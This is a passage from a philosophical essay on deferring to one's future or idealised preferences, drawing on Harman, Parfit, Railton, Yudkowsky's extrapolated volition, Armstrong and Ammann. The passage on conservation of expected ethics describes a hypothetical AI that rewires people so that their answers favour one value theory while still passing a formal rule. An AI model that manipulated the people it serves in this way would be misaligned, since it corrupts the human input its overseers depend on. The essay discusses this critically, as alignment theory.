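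The Dutch book argument is much weaker in these cases. Someone who expects to take LSQ and refuses to believe that she will be able to fly can still lose money to a bookmaker who waits for the drug to work. Briggs argues that this exposes only self-doubt, a suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be flawed, which can be perfectly coherent. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that without the assumption that people are infallible in certain respects, a person who violates the reflection principle but updates properly on her evidence faces no sure loss.

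### Can a later desire be mistaken?

Another of Briggs's cases is closer to a change of values. You are agnostic and are thinking of taking a doctorate at William James University, where the professors all believe that people may choose what to believe. You are 90% confident that you would come out believing in God. You might think the doctorate would ruin your standards of evidence, teach you to gather a more sentimental type of evidence that you have so far been bad at gathering, or do some of both. How far you should defer to your future self depends on which you think is right.

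Ruth could wonder the same about ten years among ambitious surgeons. But for beliefs, Dᵣ compares the later credence with the one the evidence supports. The same correction works for desires only if there is something a desire ought to match.

According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Many philosophers think that David Lewis showed this thesis to be inconsistent with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis relied on a condition that is inconsistent with the theory he assumed, but it also rejects every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. If some version is correct, a drug that makes cruelty seem good is exactly like LSQ, and the exception for beliefs also applies to desires.

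If instead there is no fact about the good for the later self to get wrong, a defender of deference may conclude that nothing could disqualify her, since she can't be mistaken. But it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that she isn't an expert, since people consult experts because they are more likely to be right. The person who will eat tomorrow's lunch needs no expertise to have the last word on it, because it only has to please her. But Ruth's view of whether professional standing is worth having concerns her whole life, including the years she is living now.

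One could also define a distorted desire without appealing to facts about the good. Briggs's formula measures distortion against the person's own present opinions about what each piece of evidence would support. For desires, the equivalent standard is what Ruth would now want, given each thing she might learn. Any change that goes beyond learning then counts as distortion. This definition is coherent, but it gives Ruth's later self authority only as a better-informed agent of her present self.

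### The robot that rewires people

One way to avoid these questions might be to require only that a person's current values match the average of the values they expect to have later. Conservation of expected ethics requires this, and Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment that it is roughly the same as weak desire reflection. It rules out some bad behaviour, such as Armstrong's standard example of a child who strongly suspects that any parent would say stealing cookies is wrong, and so takes one without asking. If the child already knows what the answer would be, its morality should reflect that answer whether or not it asks.

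Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, found that the requirement permits far too much. Suppose an AI system thinks two accounts of human values, v and w, are equally likely to be correct, and will update on people's answers. It can ask casually, ask emphatically, not ask, or build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other. If each answer is equally likely and the system will believe it completely, the expected probability of v is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5, the same as before, so the requirement is met. The requirement would even permit a robot that works out what people are going to say and rewires them to say the opposite.

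The second robot satisfies the rule only because people start out equally likely to give either answer. If they were 70% likely to answer v, reversing their answers would cut the expected probability of v from 0.7 to 0.3, which the rule would forbid. The random robot could still comply by producing v 70% of the time. Armstrong's stronger condition, under which the expectation must stay the same given any fact, would exclude both robots if what people would have said undisturbed counts as one of the facts. But adding that fact requires first deciding, on grounds other than an average, that the undisturbed answer is the one to respect.

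### Being glad afterwards

Many people make decisions by asking whether they will later be glad of them. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with a case where this works well. Harman was deciding whether to write or go to a film, realised she would be glad the next day if she wrote, and concluded that she should. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of conceiving a child. The girl knows that if she has the baby she will love him and be glad he exists, but it doesn't follow that she should conceive now.

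Harman states the principle that would justify both conclusions. If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to evaluate them, she should prefer it now. These conditions exclude preferences caused by a drug that makes people happy with disastrous choices, or by an expedition whose misleading evidence convinces the explorer that she has made a great discovery. The principle therefore includes a requirement of trust much like Briggs's, but Harman argues that the principle is still false.

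Harman rejects one possible defence of deferring, that love has clouded the young mother's judgement. The mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better had she waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Her preference has changed because she now loves her child. What it is reasonable to prefer changes as people form attachments and become different, whereas the truth that people aim at in their beliefs about a given matter stays the same.

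Harman's other main case, which is more controversial, concerns parents deciding whether to approve a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they refuse, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character owes much to deafness, and they will reasonably be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness closes off important possibilities and the value of deaf culture doesn't make up for that loss. Some deaf advocates reject that judgement. But her objection to the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not *required* to prefer refusing. She can also make the objection using the teenager's case, which doesn't involve deafness.

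Howard criticized the clown's father for ignoring how his son would have felt about the alternative. The same criticism applies to the teenager, who would be just as glad of a different child if she waited until her twenties. Harman accepts this but thinks it misses part of the mistake. If it were the whole mistake, one might say that the girl can't go wrong, since she will be glad either way, but conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable. Choosing whatever one will be *more* glad of doesn't solve the problem either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that she shouldn't have a fifth child, but who would be more intensely glad of that child than of any prudent decision.

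Harman notes that these cases don't refute Arntzenius's original maxim. The maxim forbids choices one will regret, and the teenager will regret neither option, so it gives her no guidance. The young mother, unlike the victim of a campaign, came to her preference without manipulation and has every right to it, but that preference is still a poor reason for a fourteen-year-old to have a baby.

### A Russian who expects to lose his ideals

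In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who tries to stop his later self from getting what that self will want. The man is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is a corrupted later self.

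If the young man is certain that he will later want to keep the land, then under desire reflection he should want to keep it now. Nagel's principle also seems to support the older man, since a middle-aged landowner would presumably have reasons of his own. The young man can reply that his older self will want the land but have no good reason to keep it. That reply depends on his present ideals, but so far nobody has given him a neutral reason to abandon them.

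His precaution may still be a mistake. Perhaps by middle age he will have watched neighbouring peasants receive land without seed or tools and lose it to moneylenders within two years. His change of mind would then be like advice from a better-informed friend, but he has made sure that nobody can act on it. Or perhaps he will only have grown used to living comfortably. The forecast that he will want to keep the land doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the promise binds his wife in both. He could instead have asked her to refuse his later request unless he told her something about the peasants that he hadn't known when he signed. She would have found it difficult to judge whether the news was a reason or an excuse, but she would have been free to consider it.

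### Choices that create their own judges

The same difficulty arises in public policy. Supporters of nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, often say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this standard clear enough when people already know what they want or need help with self-control, but unclear when they would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but in a parallel world she starts with another plan and prefers that one.

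Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to transformative experiences. The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach people something they could not otherwise have known, such as what it is like to fall in love, and that also change their core preferences. Paul and Sunstein argue that the standard gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy with whatever they chose. They think welfare criteria may settle some of these cases, although very different goods may be impossible to compare on one scale. But a policymaker who uses those criteria is asking which life would go better, and is no longer deferring to anyone's later verdict.

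Ruth might consult people who have already made the choice. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on what others tell her about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents are bad witnesses because they focus on how glad they are that their children exist, and don't realise that this gladness would be reasonable whether or not having them was the better choice. Ruth's colleagues may have the same trouble. Those who went abroad have friends, spouses and reputations there, and would find it hard to wish they had stayed home. Ruth would learn more by asking them how often they saw their parents.

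### Conditions of trust

Not every later preference depends on the choice in this way. Harman considers the principle that if a person will reasonably be glad to have done something, and would reasonably regret not doing it, then she should do it. None of her cases refutes this principle. She leaves open whether there are reasonable aversions, the reverse of a mother's love, that would make someone regret a right choice. If there are none, agreement between a person's possible later selves is better evidence of what she should do than the satisfaction of any one of them, provided nobody has arranged the agreement.

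Suppose Ruth asks whether to keep up her medical licence at home while she is abroad. She doesn't want to do the paperwork, but she expects that at forty-five she will be glad if she has done it and sorry if she hasn't, whether or not she has come home by then. She expects this because surgeons learn over the years how many overseas posts end early, and she thinks that fact would be a good reason to renew. Her later preference doesn't depend on loving someone she would otherwise never have met, and nobody profits by giving it to her. If the licensing board had spent years persuading expatriate surgeons that they would be lost without a licence, she should trust the preference less, much as she would discount Persi's report of the coin.

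With those conditions met, she should do the paperwork. Harman would treat her future gladness as evidence that renewing is right. Someone who believes that a person's good consists in getting what she wants would say that satisfying the later desire is part of what makes renewing good for her. Both would tell her to renew, but their advice would differ if she were going to want the licence only because the board had made her want it.

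## Deferring to an idealised future self

The licensing board could make Ruth want to keep her licence, but it can't change what she would have wanted if she had known all the facts and the board had left her alone. So perhaps she should defer to an idealised self, a hypothetical version of her with more information, more time to think or better judgement. Several philosophers have held that what is good for someone depends on what such a self would want.

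### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton gave one of the best-known accounts of this kind in 1986. On his account, something is good for a person if she would want her actual self to want it, were she to know everything relevant about herself and her circumstances, imagine it all vividly, and make no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

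The informed self serves as an adviser rather than a model to copy. A Ruth who knew everything would already speak the language of the country she may move to, so she wouldn't need lessons. She would still want the actual Ruth, who doesn't speak it, to take some.

Lonnie's adviser needs to know only a little medicine, but Ruth's would need to know from the inside what ten years abroad and ten years at home are like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person may be unable to know all this. If she lives through the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. A Ruth who has already had a brilliant career abroad can't find out what it is like to stay at home and never wonder about leaving. Perhaps she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that someone who had suddenly remembered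 so many lives would judge them well. He also worried that the informed self might see the ordinary person's existence much as people now see life with severe brain damage, and think that person better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that what people notice and care about in a life depends on their character. A restless person and a placid one could learn the same facts about a quiet life near Ruth's parents and respond to different things in it. The adviser must have some character, and none is neutral. If learning everything gives the adviser a character very unlike Ruth's, it is unclear why Ruth should take her advice.

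A defender could ask for less, such as only the information relevant to the decision. That is enough for Lonnie, whose aim is to feel better. Ruth is partly deciding what to aim at, so people may disagree about which information is relevant to her decision.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, made a more elaborate proposal about what a very powerful AI system should be for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under improved conditions, such as knowing more.

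Yudkowsky lists four improvements: people would know more, think faster (which he stretches to include thinking better), be more the people they wished they were, and have "grown up farther together". The third goes well beyond helping someone find a diamond. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth improvement because people develop in company, and he thinks nobody should take advice from the person they would become alone in a padded cell.

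The word "coherent" refers to agreement among people's volitions, since the proposal was for humanity as a whole. But Yudkowsky describes three ways a single person's extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

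Yudkowsky suggested that spread and distance should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. That is a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Where people's futures depend on decisions they have yet to make, the system should leave the options open. Later in the essay, he had second thoughts about building the rules on influence into the starting design, because they could make a mistaken design too hard to replace.

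A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a more demanding idealisation, in which people would know everything the AI system knew, consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly. Such a person would be very different from Fred, who only looks into a box.

### Why this seems to stop the campaigner

The people who define an idealised Ana's conditions can remove pressure by leaving out the campaigner whom the clinics sent to Ana, so that he has no effect on her idealised self. They can also remove ignorance by stipulating that she knows who paid him.

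Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* considers a pill that would make someone believe it is right to murder children. The page argues that taking the pill wouldn't make the murders right, just as a drug that makes someone miscount the apples on a table doesn't change how many there are. On this theory, what "right" means for a person is fixed by extrapolating from her mind at one moment, so if she later takes the pill, she will want to do something that isn't right.

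This is an advantage over deferring to what Ana will actually want, because the clinics can't change where the extrapolation starts. But they can still change what people believe she would want. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so whoever writes Ana's instructions has to guess at the result, and the clinics could pay experts to testify that a wiser Ana would prefer comfort. Yudkowsky sees this danger in everyday life. He advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and not to believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests.

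The stipulation must also specify which influences to keep and which to remove. An idealised Ana must hear arguments, but some arguments change minds for bad reasons. Arbital allows only arguments that aren't "hacking my brain", as rotating spiral patterns might. To tell valid arguments from those that merely change minds, it relies on conditions that people would endorse. Spirals are easy to classify, but Armstrong's pleasant ten-minute conversation is harder because it might or might not be brainwashing, and calling the listener idealised doesn't make it easier to tell.

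### Thinking that changes the thinker

Deferring to an idealised self can be risky even if nobody tries to manipulate her and she only thinks. In *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, Armstrong discusses proposals to leave important decisions to a version of oneself who has reflected for that long. People had told him that designing a safe AI system takes a lot of thinking anyway, so it couldn't matter if a copy of oneself did the thinking. He answers that thinking can mean solving a particular problem or changing one's own values, and that delegating the second is much riskier.

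He compares two requests. One is to do whatever a copy of him would have done after thinking about morality for ten thousand years, which he says seems very likely to cause value drift. The other is to have ten copies of him spend a week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. The second seems much safer to him. The copies have little time to change in a week, the question is narrow, and they return very little. Someone else can also check a proof without sharing the values of whoever wrote it, whereas people could check ten thousand years of moral reflection only by comparing its conclusions with what they already think.

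Armstrong had earlier told a story, in *Mahatma Armstrong*, about where such reflection might lead. It goes through seven versions of himself:

1. The first Armstrong would like to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. The second wants to go further. He makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans, counting everyone's welfare equally, and cares more about animals than before.
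3. The third can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth notices that sentience has no clear definition and extends his concern to all living things.
5. The fifth finds that the boundary of life is unclear too, since viruses are hard to place. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. The sixth reflects that there may be beauty in anything, for the right beholder, and makes himself value everything.
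7. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep whatever objects remain in a world of stasis.

Each of these men is the person the one before him wanted to be, and nobody has drugged or deceived any of them. But the first Armstrong would be appalled by the seventh. Armstrong claims only that such a path is possible. He concludes that people can trust the person they want to be to act well, but can't trust that person to want to become the right person, especially after several rounds.

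Armstrong gives the seventh man's values no credit for having grown out of his own. He says that torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too. An imagined opponent objects that the seventh man's case is completely different, because Armstrong would have followed that path willingly while learning more and gaining control of his motives. Armstrong replies that now he knows where the path ends, he must make sure to want a different one.

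### Where did he go wrong?

Many commenters on Armstrong's post thought the later men reason badly. The fifth resolves to value worthwhile things without specifying which things are worthwhile. The fourth assumes that if sentience has no sharp boundary, every living thing must matter equally, which doesn't follow. The first man wanted to care more, whereas most of the later ones extend their care to new kinds of thing. Someone who thought more clearly at each stage ought to catch such mistakes.

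This is a good criticism of the story, but a cleverer story could avoid these particular mistakes. One commenter imagined asking an AI system to prevent such outcomes. The system asks which step to forbid first, and by what general rule, and its owner has to ask for extra intelligence to answer. Other commenters gave conflicting answers. One blamed the first step, since getting several steps right without knowing what one was doing would be a strange coincidence. Another blamed only the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.

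A more serious criticism is that the first Armstrong rejects the result because it shocks him. One commenter pictured an eighteenth-century white man refusing to give black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Another imagined children who learn that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and so treat growing up as a problem to solve. If people could veto any conclusion that upset them, many would never lose their prejudices.

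The commenters looked for something between a veto and full deference. One suggested allowing only two or three rounds of change, so that nobody could move far before checking where they had got to. Another suggested having the first and last selves debate, and accepting the last self's values only if the first self came to agree. But a highly intelligent last self might regard hypnosis as an ordinary and ethical way to talk to less intelligent people, so the debate would need rules about persuasion, and the two selves might not accept the same rules.

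Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict, which is less than a veto because it leaves room for smaller corrections. He should treat a shocking conclusion as evidence of a mistake, and suspect one more strongly if he can find a bad step in the reasoning. The eighteenth-century man had no bad step to point to. He had a false picture of the people he was excluding, and more information should have corrected it.

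### Could the idealised self guard against drift?

Wei Dai, replying to Armstrong's post on the ten thousand years, asked why anyone needed to solve the problem in advance, since an idealised self with thousands of years could spend the first few working out how to protect itself against drift during the rest. Dai thought it more urgent to design a society for a group of simulated people, because a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad.

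Armstrong answered that people who proposed such schemes often hadn't considered value drift when he raised it with them. If one of them had entered the simulation at that point, he would have expected the project to fail. He said he barely trusted himself to do better, and would expect to fail if he had to preserve his own values using only what the simulation provided.

He also thought the word "simulation" made people less careful. If someone proposed locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, everybody would see the flaws. The researchers would lose the colleagues, rival institutions and surrounding culture that normally correct them. A simulation could be stranger still, since whoever ran it could alter the researchers' emotions or make them tired. He thought the idea might work, but only after careful planning with a lot of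 psychologists and some anthropologists.

Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part, but added that ordinary life may soon become just as alien. People might then drift less in a well-designed virtual environment than outside one. Another commenter proposed a virtual town for a research team, with at least thirty inhabitants and ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. The team would have about five years to work on problems such as drift. This commenter agreed that thinking for much longer than a human lifetime would be dangerous.

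Dai's suggestion is reasonable for someone who knows roughly what drift would look like. The first Armstrong could have spent his early years studying the dangers of vague concepts and stopped before he started worrying about viruses. But to guard against drift in general, he would have to distinguish it from moral progress, and people want an idealised self partly because they can't make that distinction themselves. If he guarded against every large change, he would lock in the values he started with.

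These details matter even if nobody ever builds a simulation, because the question of what Ruth would want after a thousand years of thought has no answer until someone specifies whether she has company, whether she sleeps, and who brings her news.

### The order of arguments

Two people could describe equally sensible conditions for Ruth's thinking and get different answers, perhaps only because she hears the arguments in a different order. For example, suppose Ana's brother, who divides his ten points equally between candour and comfort, moves halfway towards the view each good argument supports. If he hears the case for candour first, he goes from 5 points for candour to 7.5, and the case for comfort then brings him down to 3.75. In the opposite order, he drops to 2.5 and then rises to 6.25. He ends up preferring comfort in the first case and candour in the second, although he has heard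 the same two arguments and has the same information.

More time doesn't necessarily help either. If he keeps returning to the two arguments in turn, he ends up swinging between about 6.7 and 3.3 forever, and what he wants depends on when someone stops him. Real people don't follow such a simple rule, but the first book they read or friend they talk to often affects what they make of the next. People who revise probabilities strictly on evidence reach the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, but there is no generally accepted rule of that kind for deciding what to care about.

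If the order in which people hear things affects their idealised preferences, those preferences can still be manipulated. Instead of sending someone to Ana's brother, the clinics can persuade whoever defines his idealised self that he should hear about candour first, which sounds harmless. Asking the idealised self afterwards whether the order was good doesn't help much, because a man who has come to value comfort may well approve of the order that led him to it.

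It seems better to defer only where the two orders agree than to average over them. The average for Ana's brother is exactly 5, where he started, and with more arguments someone would have to decide how to weight the orders. He might conclude in either order that doctors must not lie about a disease they can treat, which would be useful even though it left his main question open. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where a volition is unpredictable has a similar effect.

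Careful reflection might lead nearly everyone to the same conclusions. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, or to essentially the same one. A commenter on Armstrong's story remarked that if very many starting points lead to only a few endings, the process may be determining the outcome more than the original values do. Another saw nothing suspicious in this, since there may be fewer good endings than starting points. Convergence alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because people may agree either because they reasoned well or because the same influence distorted their judgment.

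### Mistaken means and changed ends

Idealisation works best for people like Lonnie, who have a definite goal but are wrong about how to achieve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat informed preferences as a partial solution of this kind. This solution suits changes that come only from learning, where the later self is like Arntzenius's better-informed friend. One could extend it to what Ruth would come to want if she thought harder about her values.

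They distinguish this from a genuine change of values, in which a person's informed preferences change. Someone's values may drift, or they may choose to live differently or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no better informed or more rational than the earlier ones, so more information doesn't help us decide which to follow.

Suppose Parfit's young Russian and the landowner he will become both know exactly what happens to peasants who receive land. If they had disagreed only about whether giving the land away would help, they should now agree. But the older man may accept that it would help and no longer care very much. In that case, the young man would still give the land away and the older man would keep it, even though both are fully informed.

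Arbital proposes extrapolating from the person as he is at a single moment. That gives one answer for the young man at twenty-five and another for the landowner at fifty, and it doesn't settle which of them should control the estate. For Ruth, who is deciding now, it means extrapolating from what she values at thirty-five. This protects her from anything the licensing board does later, and it can include whatever she would learn in ten years abroad. It may still miss changes that don't come from learning. If she has a daughter there, she will love the girl and want different things as a result, whereas an idealised Ruth of thirty-five could know every fact about the child without loving her.

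## Accepting later preferences only if they were formed in the right way

Most people would respect what Ruth comes to want out of love for a daughter, and discount what she comes to want because the licensing board has worked on her for ten years. Neither change comes from learning, so the difference is apparently in how each came about. This suggests that we should defer to a later preference, whatever it is for, if it resulted from a legitimate change, meaning a process that doesn't discredit the result. It is hard to specify which processes discredit a preference.

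### Two killers with the same values

Some philosophers deny that it matters how a desire was formed. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for what they do when they identify with the desires that move them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later explained this as satisfaction with one's motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance. If a man acts on a desire that he has no reservations about and that fits the rest of his psychology, Frankfurt thought that "it really does not matter how he got that way". He applied this even to someone given an entirely new character by a manipulator. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he saw no relevant difference between natural forces and deliberate manipulation by another person.

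Cyr's *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists* quotes at length Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample, which concerns Chuck and Beth. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was young, he tortured animals and sometimes felt guilty, so he deliberately hardened himself. Beth was a petty and somewhat cruel teenager who made herself kind through hard work. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants a copy of Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection it fits everything she now values, and she concludes that she has finally seen through morality. She kills him that afternoon. The psychologists restore her old values the following night.

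Beth and Chuck have the same values when they kill and are equally wholehearted about them, so Frankfurt would have to hold both responsible. But most people would blame Chuck and excuse Beth, and the difference between them is in their histories.

Frankfurt and Mele disagree about blame, which is separate from deference. Someone could blame Beth for the murder and still refuse to treat her wishes that afternoon as settling what was good for her. But the example also applies well to deference. If someone had to write instructions for Beth's future on the day of the murder, they would surely consult the preferences she had when she went to bed the night before rather than the ones she woke up with.

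Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the condition that he draws from such cases. A person isn't responsible for an action if the following are all true:

- For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- The person was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which they weren't to blame, suddenly and radically changed those values so that the action became attractive.
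- The new values either leave the person unable to bring themselves to do otherwise, or supply the only motives they have for doing otherwise.

This condition requires only that people lack a certain kind of history. Mele doesn't require them to have a history of their own, because of imaginary cases like Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values. He isn't sure Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

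If used to filter later preferences, the condition would protect Beth and very few others. It wouldn't apply if the psychologists had changed her slightly each month for twelve years. Mele doesn't claim that the condition covers every excuse, but assessing what Ruth wants at forty-five requires a broader one.

One broader idea is that the psychologists bypassed Beth's ability to critically assess her values and decide whether to keep them. But as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out, philosophers who stress bypassing needn't claim that it always removes responsibility, since people are subject to many influences in daily life. A catchy advertising jingle also bypasses critical thought, but someone who steals the advertised chocolate is still responsible for the theft.

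Upbringing is a harder case because toddlers have hardly any critical faculties for parents to appeal to. Cyr uses this sort of luck to argue that history can't determine whether someone is responsible. People can be responsible for actions that flow from a character they had no part in choosing, and Cyr sees no relevant difference between them and victims of manipulation. In the paper on Beth and Chuck, Cyr concludes that Beth is responsible, but less so than Chuck because her character is more a matter of luck. A value synthesis could similarly give a preference with a doubtful history less weight instead of none.

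Another answer is to treat children separately. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* proposes combining Mele's requirement for mature adults with a nonhistorical theory for people just starting out, such as toddlers. This is sensible for preferences too, because a person's first values can't have passed through a process that the person accepted when there was nobody yet to accept it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly notes that if autonomy meant creating one's values from nothing, nobody would have it.

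### Learning where a desire came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman argues that someone lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make them disavow it and feel deeply alienated from it. Being alienated from a trait means wanting to reject and change it, and feeling that it constrains you as an outside force would. Christman gives the example of a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disown her devotion on discovering this, it isn't autonomous.

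The test applies to the trait in light of its history, not to the history alone. Christman's earlier test, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), was whether the person had resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted had they paid attention to it. That would count against a pianist who, as a child, would have fought every lesson had she seen how they were changing her. She can pass the later test if she accepts the person she became, even if she thinks her parents were too strict, so the later test handles most ordinary upbringings well.

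Christman's account has more trouble with Beth. If she learns on the morning of the murder what the psychologists did, she may well be grateful. The values she got from Chuck include no objection to changing other people's values, and she believes she has just seen the truth about morality. Christman does require that the reflection be free of influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, torture, or an education that leaves little room for questions. Beth's implanted values arguably guarantee her answer, but firm values of any origin do much the same. A devoted nurse who learned that she took up nursing because of a recruitment poster would almost certainly stay devoted, and nobody would conclude that her devotion wasn't her own.

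Reflection can also go wrong without outside interference. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is married and in love with his cousin but persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her. When Jude reflects, he disowns his love for her, even though it is the desire that is most his own. A reviewer of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* objects that requiring only hypothetical reflection seems too weak, since someone could meet that requirement without ever examining their life.

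If Ana came to prefer comfort, the test would be whether she would disown that preference on learning that the clinics had paid to instill it. If she would, her doctors should ignore the preference. To get around this, the clinics could have their campaigner add that sensible people don't worry about where their opinions came from.

### Sour grapes

A preference can be formed in the wrong way even if nobody manipulates it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduces adaptive preferences through the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People with adaptive preferences stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they don't notice. Suppose the hospital abroad gives the post to someone else, and within a month Ruth feels that she never much liked the country. She isn't pretending, and nobody has tried to change her mind.

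Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning. Changes from learning tend to last when the options change, whereas adaptive preferences tend to reverse. If the post became vacant again and Ruth found that she had wanted it all along, her indifference was sour grapes. If she had lost interest because she learned that the operating theatres were badly run, the vacancy wouldn't revive it.

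David Enoch suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for reasons of the wrong kind. Losing the post gives Ruth a reason to stop longing for it, since longing is unpleasant, but it doesn't make the post any worse. Enoch also argues that the adaptive preferences that lack autonomy are those shaped by injustice. On that view, Ruth's indifference may be autonomous if she lost a fair competition, while her grandmother's may not be if she gave up wanting to be a surgeon because no hospital would train a woman. This could be so even if both women went through the same mental process.

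Reversibility alone would be a poor test of which preferences to accept. A climber who loses a leg may take up chess and come to love it. If surgeons could restore the leg, he might go back to climbing and give up chess. That wouldn't show that he doesn't love chess now, or that anyone planning for his welfare should rely on what he would want with two legs.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Nora Ammann's account gives more weight to what people do while their values are changing. Her argument in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. She concludes that such systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so locking in someone's present values would also be wrong.

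The second premise matters most for deference. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. An election can be legitimate even if the voters choose badly, and she thinks a change of values can be legitimate whether or not the new values are good.

Ammann supports the premise with examples of people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys the music as much as the friend who took him. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann thinks the difference lies in how far each of them determined the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then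 exploited weaknesses in her psychology.

Ammann considers Finley's change in preferences partly legitimate and partly not. A recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed with jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no sense beforehand that jazz was worth pursuing, and the company designed the system largely to make money. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education.

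Whether slow indoctrination is ruled out depends on what "able to correct" means. Suppose Elsa's cult never locks its doors but gradually removes her wish to leave. She can still leave if she chooses to, but the cult has made sure that she won't. If that counts as losing the ability to leave, then Daniel, who no longer has any wish to give up jazz, may have lost the ability to give it up.

The path Armstrong imagined, from wanting to be more altruistic to wanting to destroy all life, also seems acceptable under this account. Each of the seven men chose his next step and could have stopped. Someone who cares only about procedure has to accept the seventh man's values or find a fault in the procedure other than a lack of self-determination.

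Welcome changes that people can't interrupt cause the opposite problem. A commenter compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse the crossing both now and after long reflection, even though they can't turn back. Ammann took this point seriously, but she was wary of appealing to what an idealised self would endorse, since a person may have several such selves and nobody knows what they would accept. She conceded that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes, such as making everyone instantly peaceful at the press of a button. Ruth's love for her daughter is probably a change people can't interrupt. She might choose to have a child, but she won't be able to slow or stop the change in herself once the child arrives, and few parents would want to.

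### Changes that people agree to

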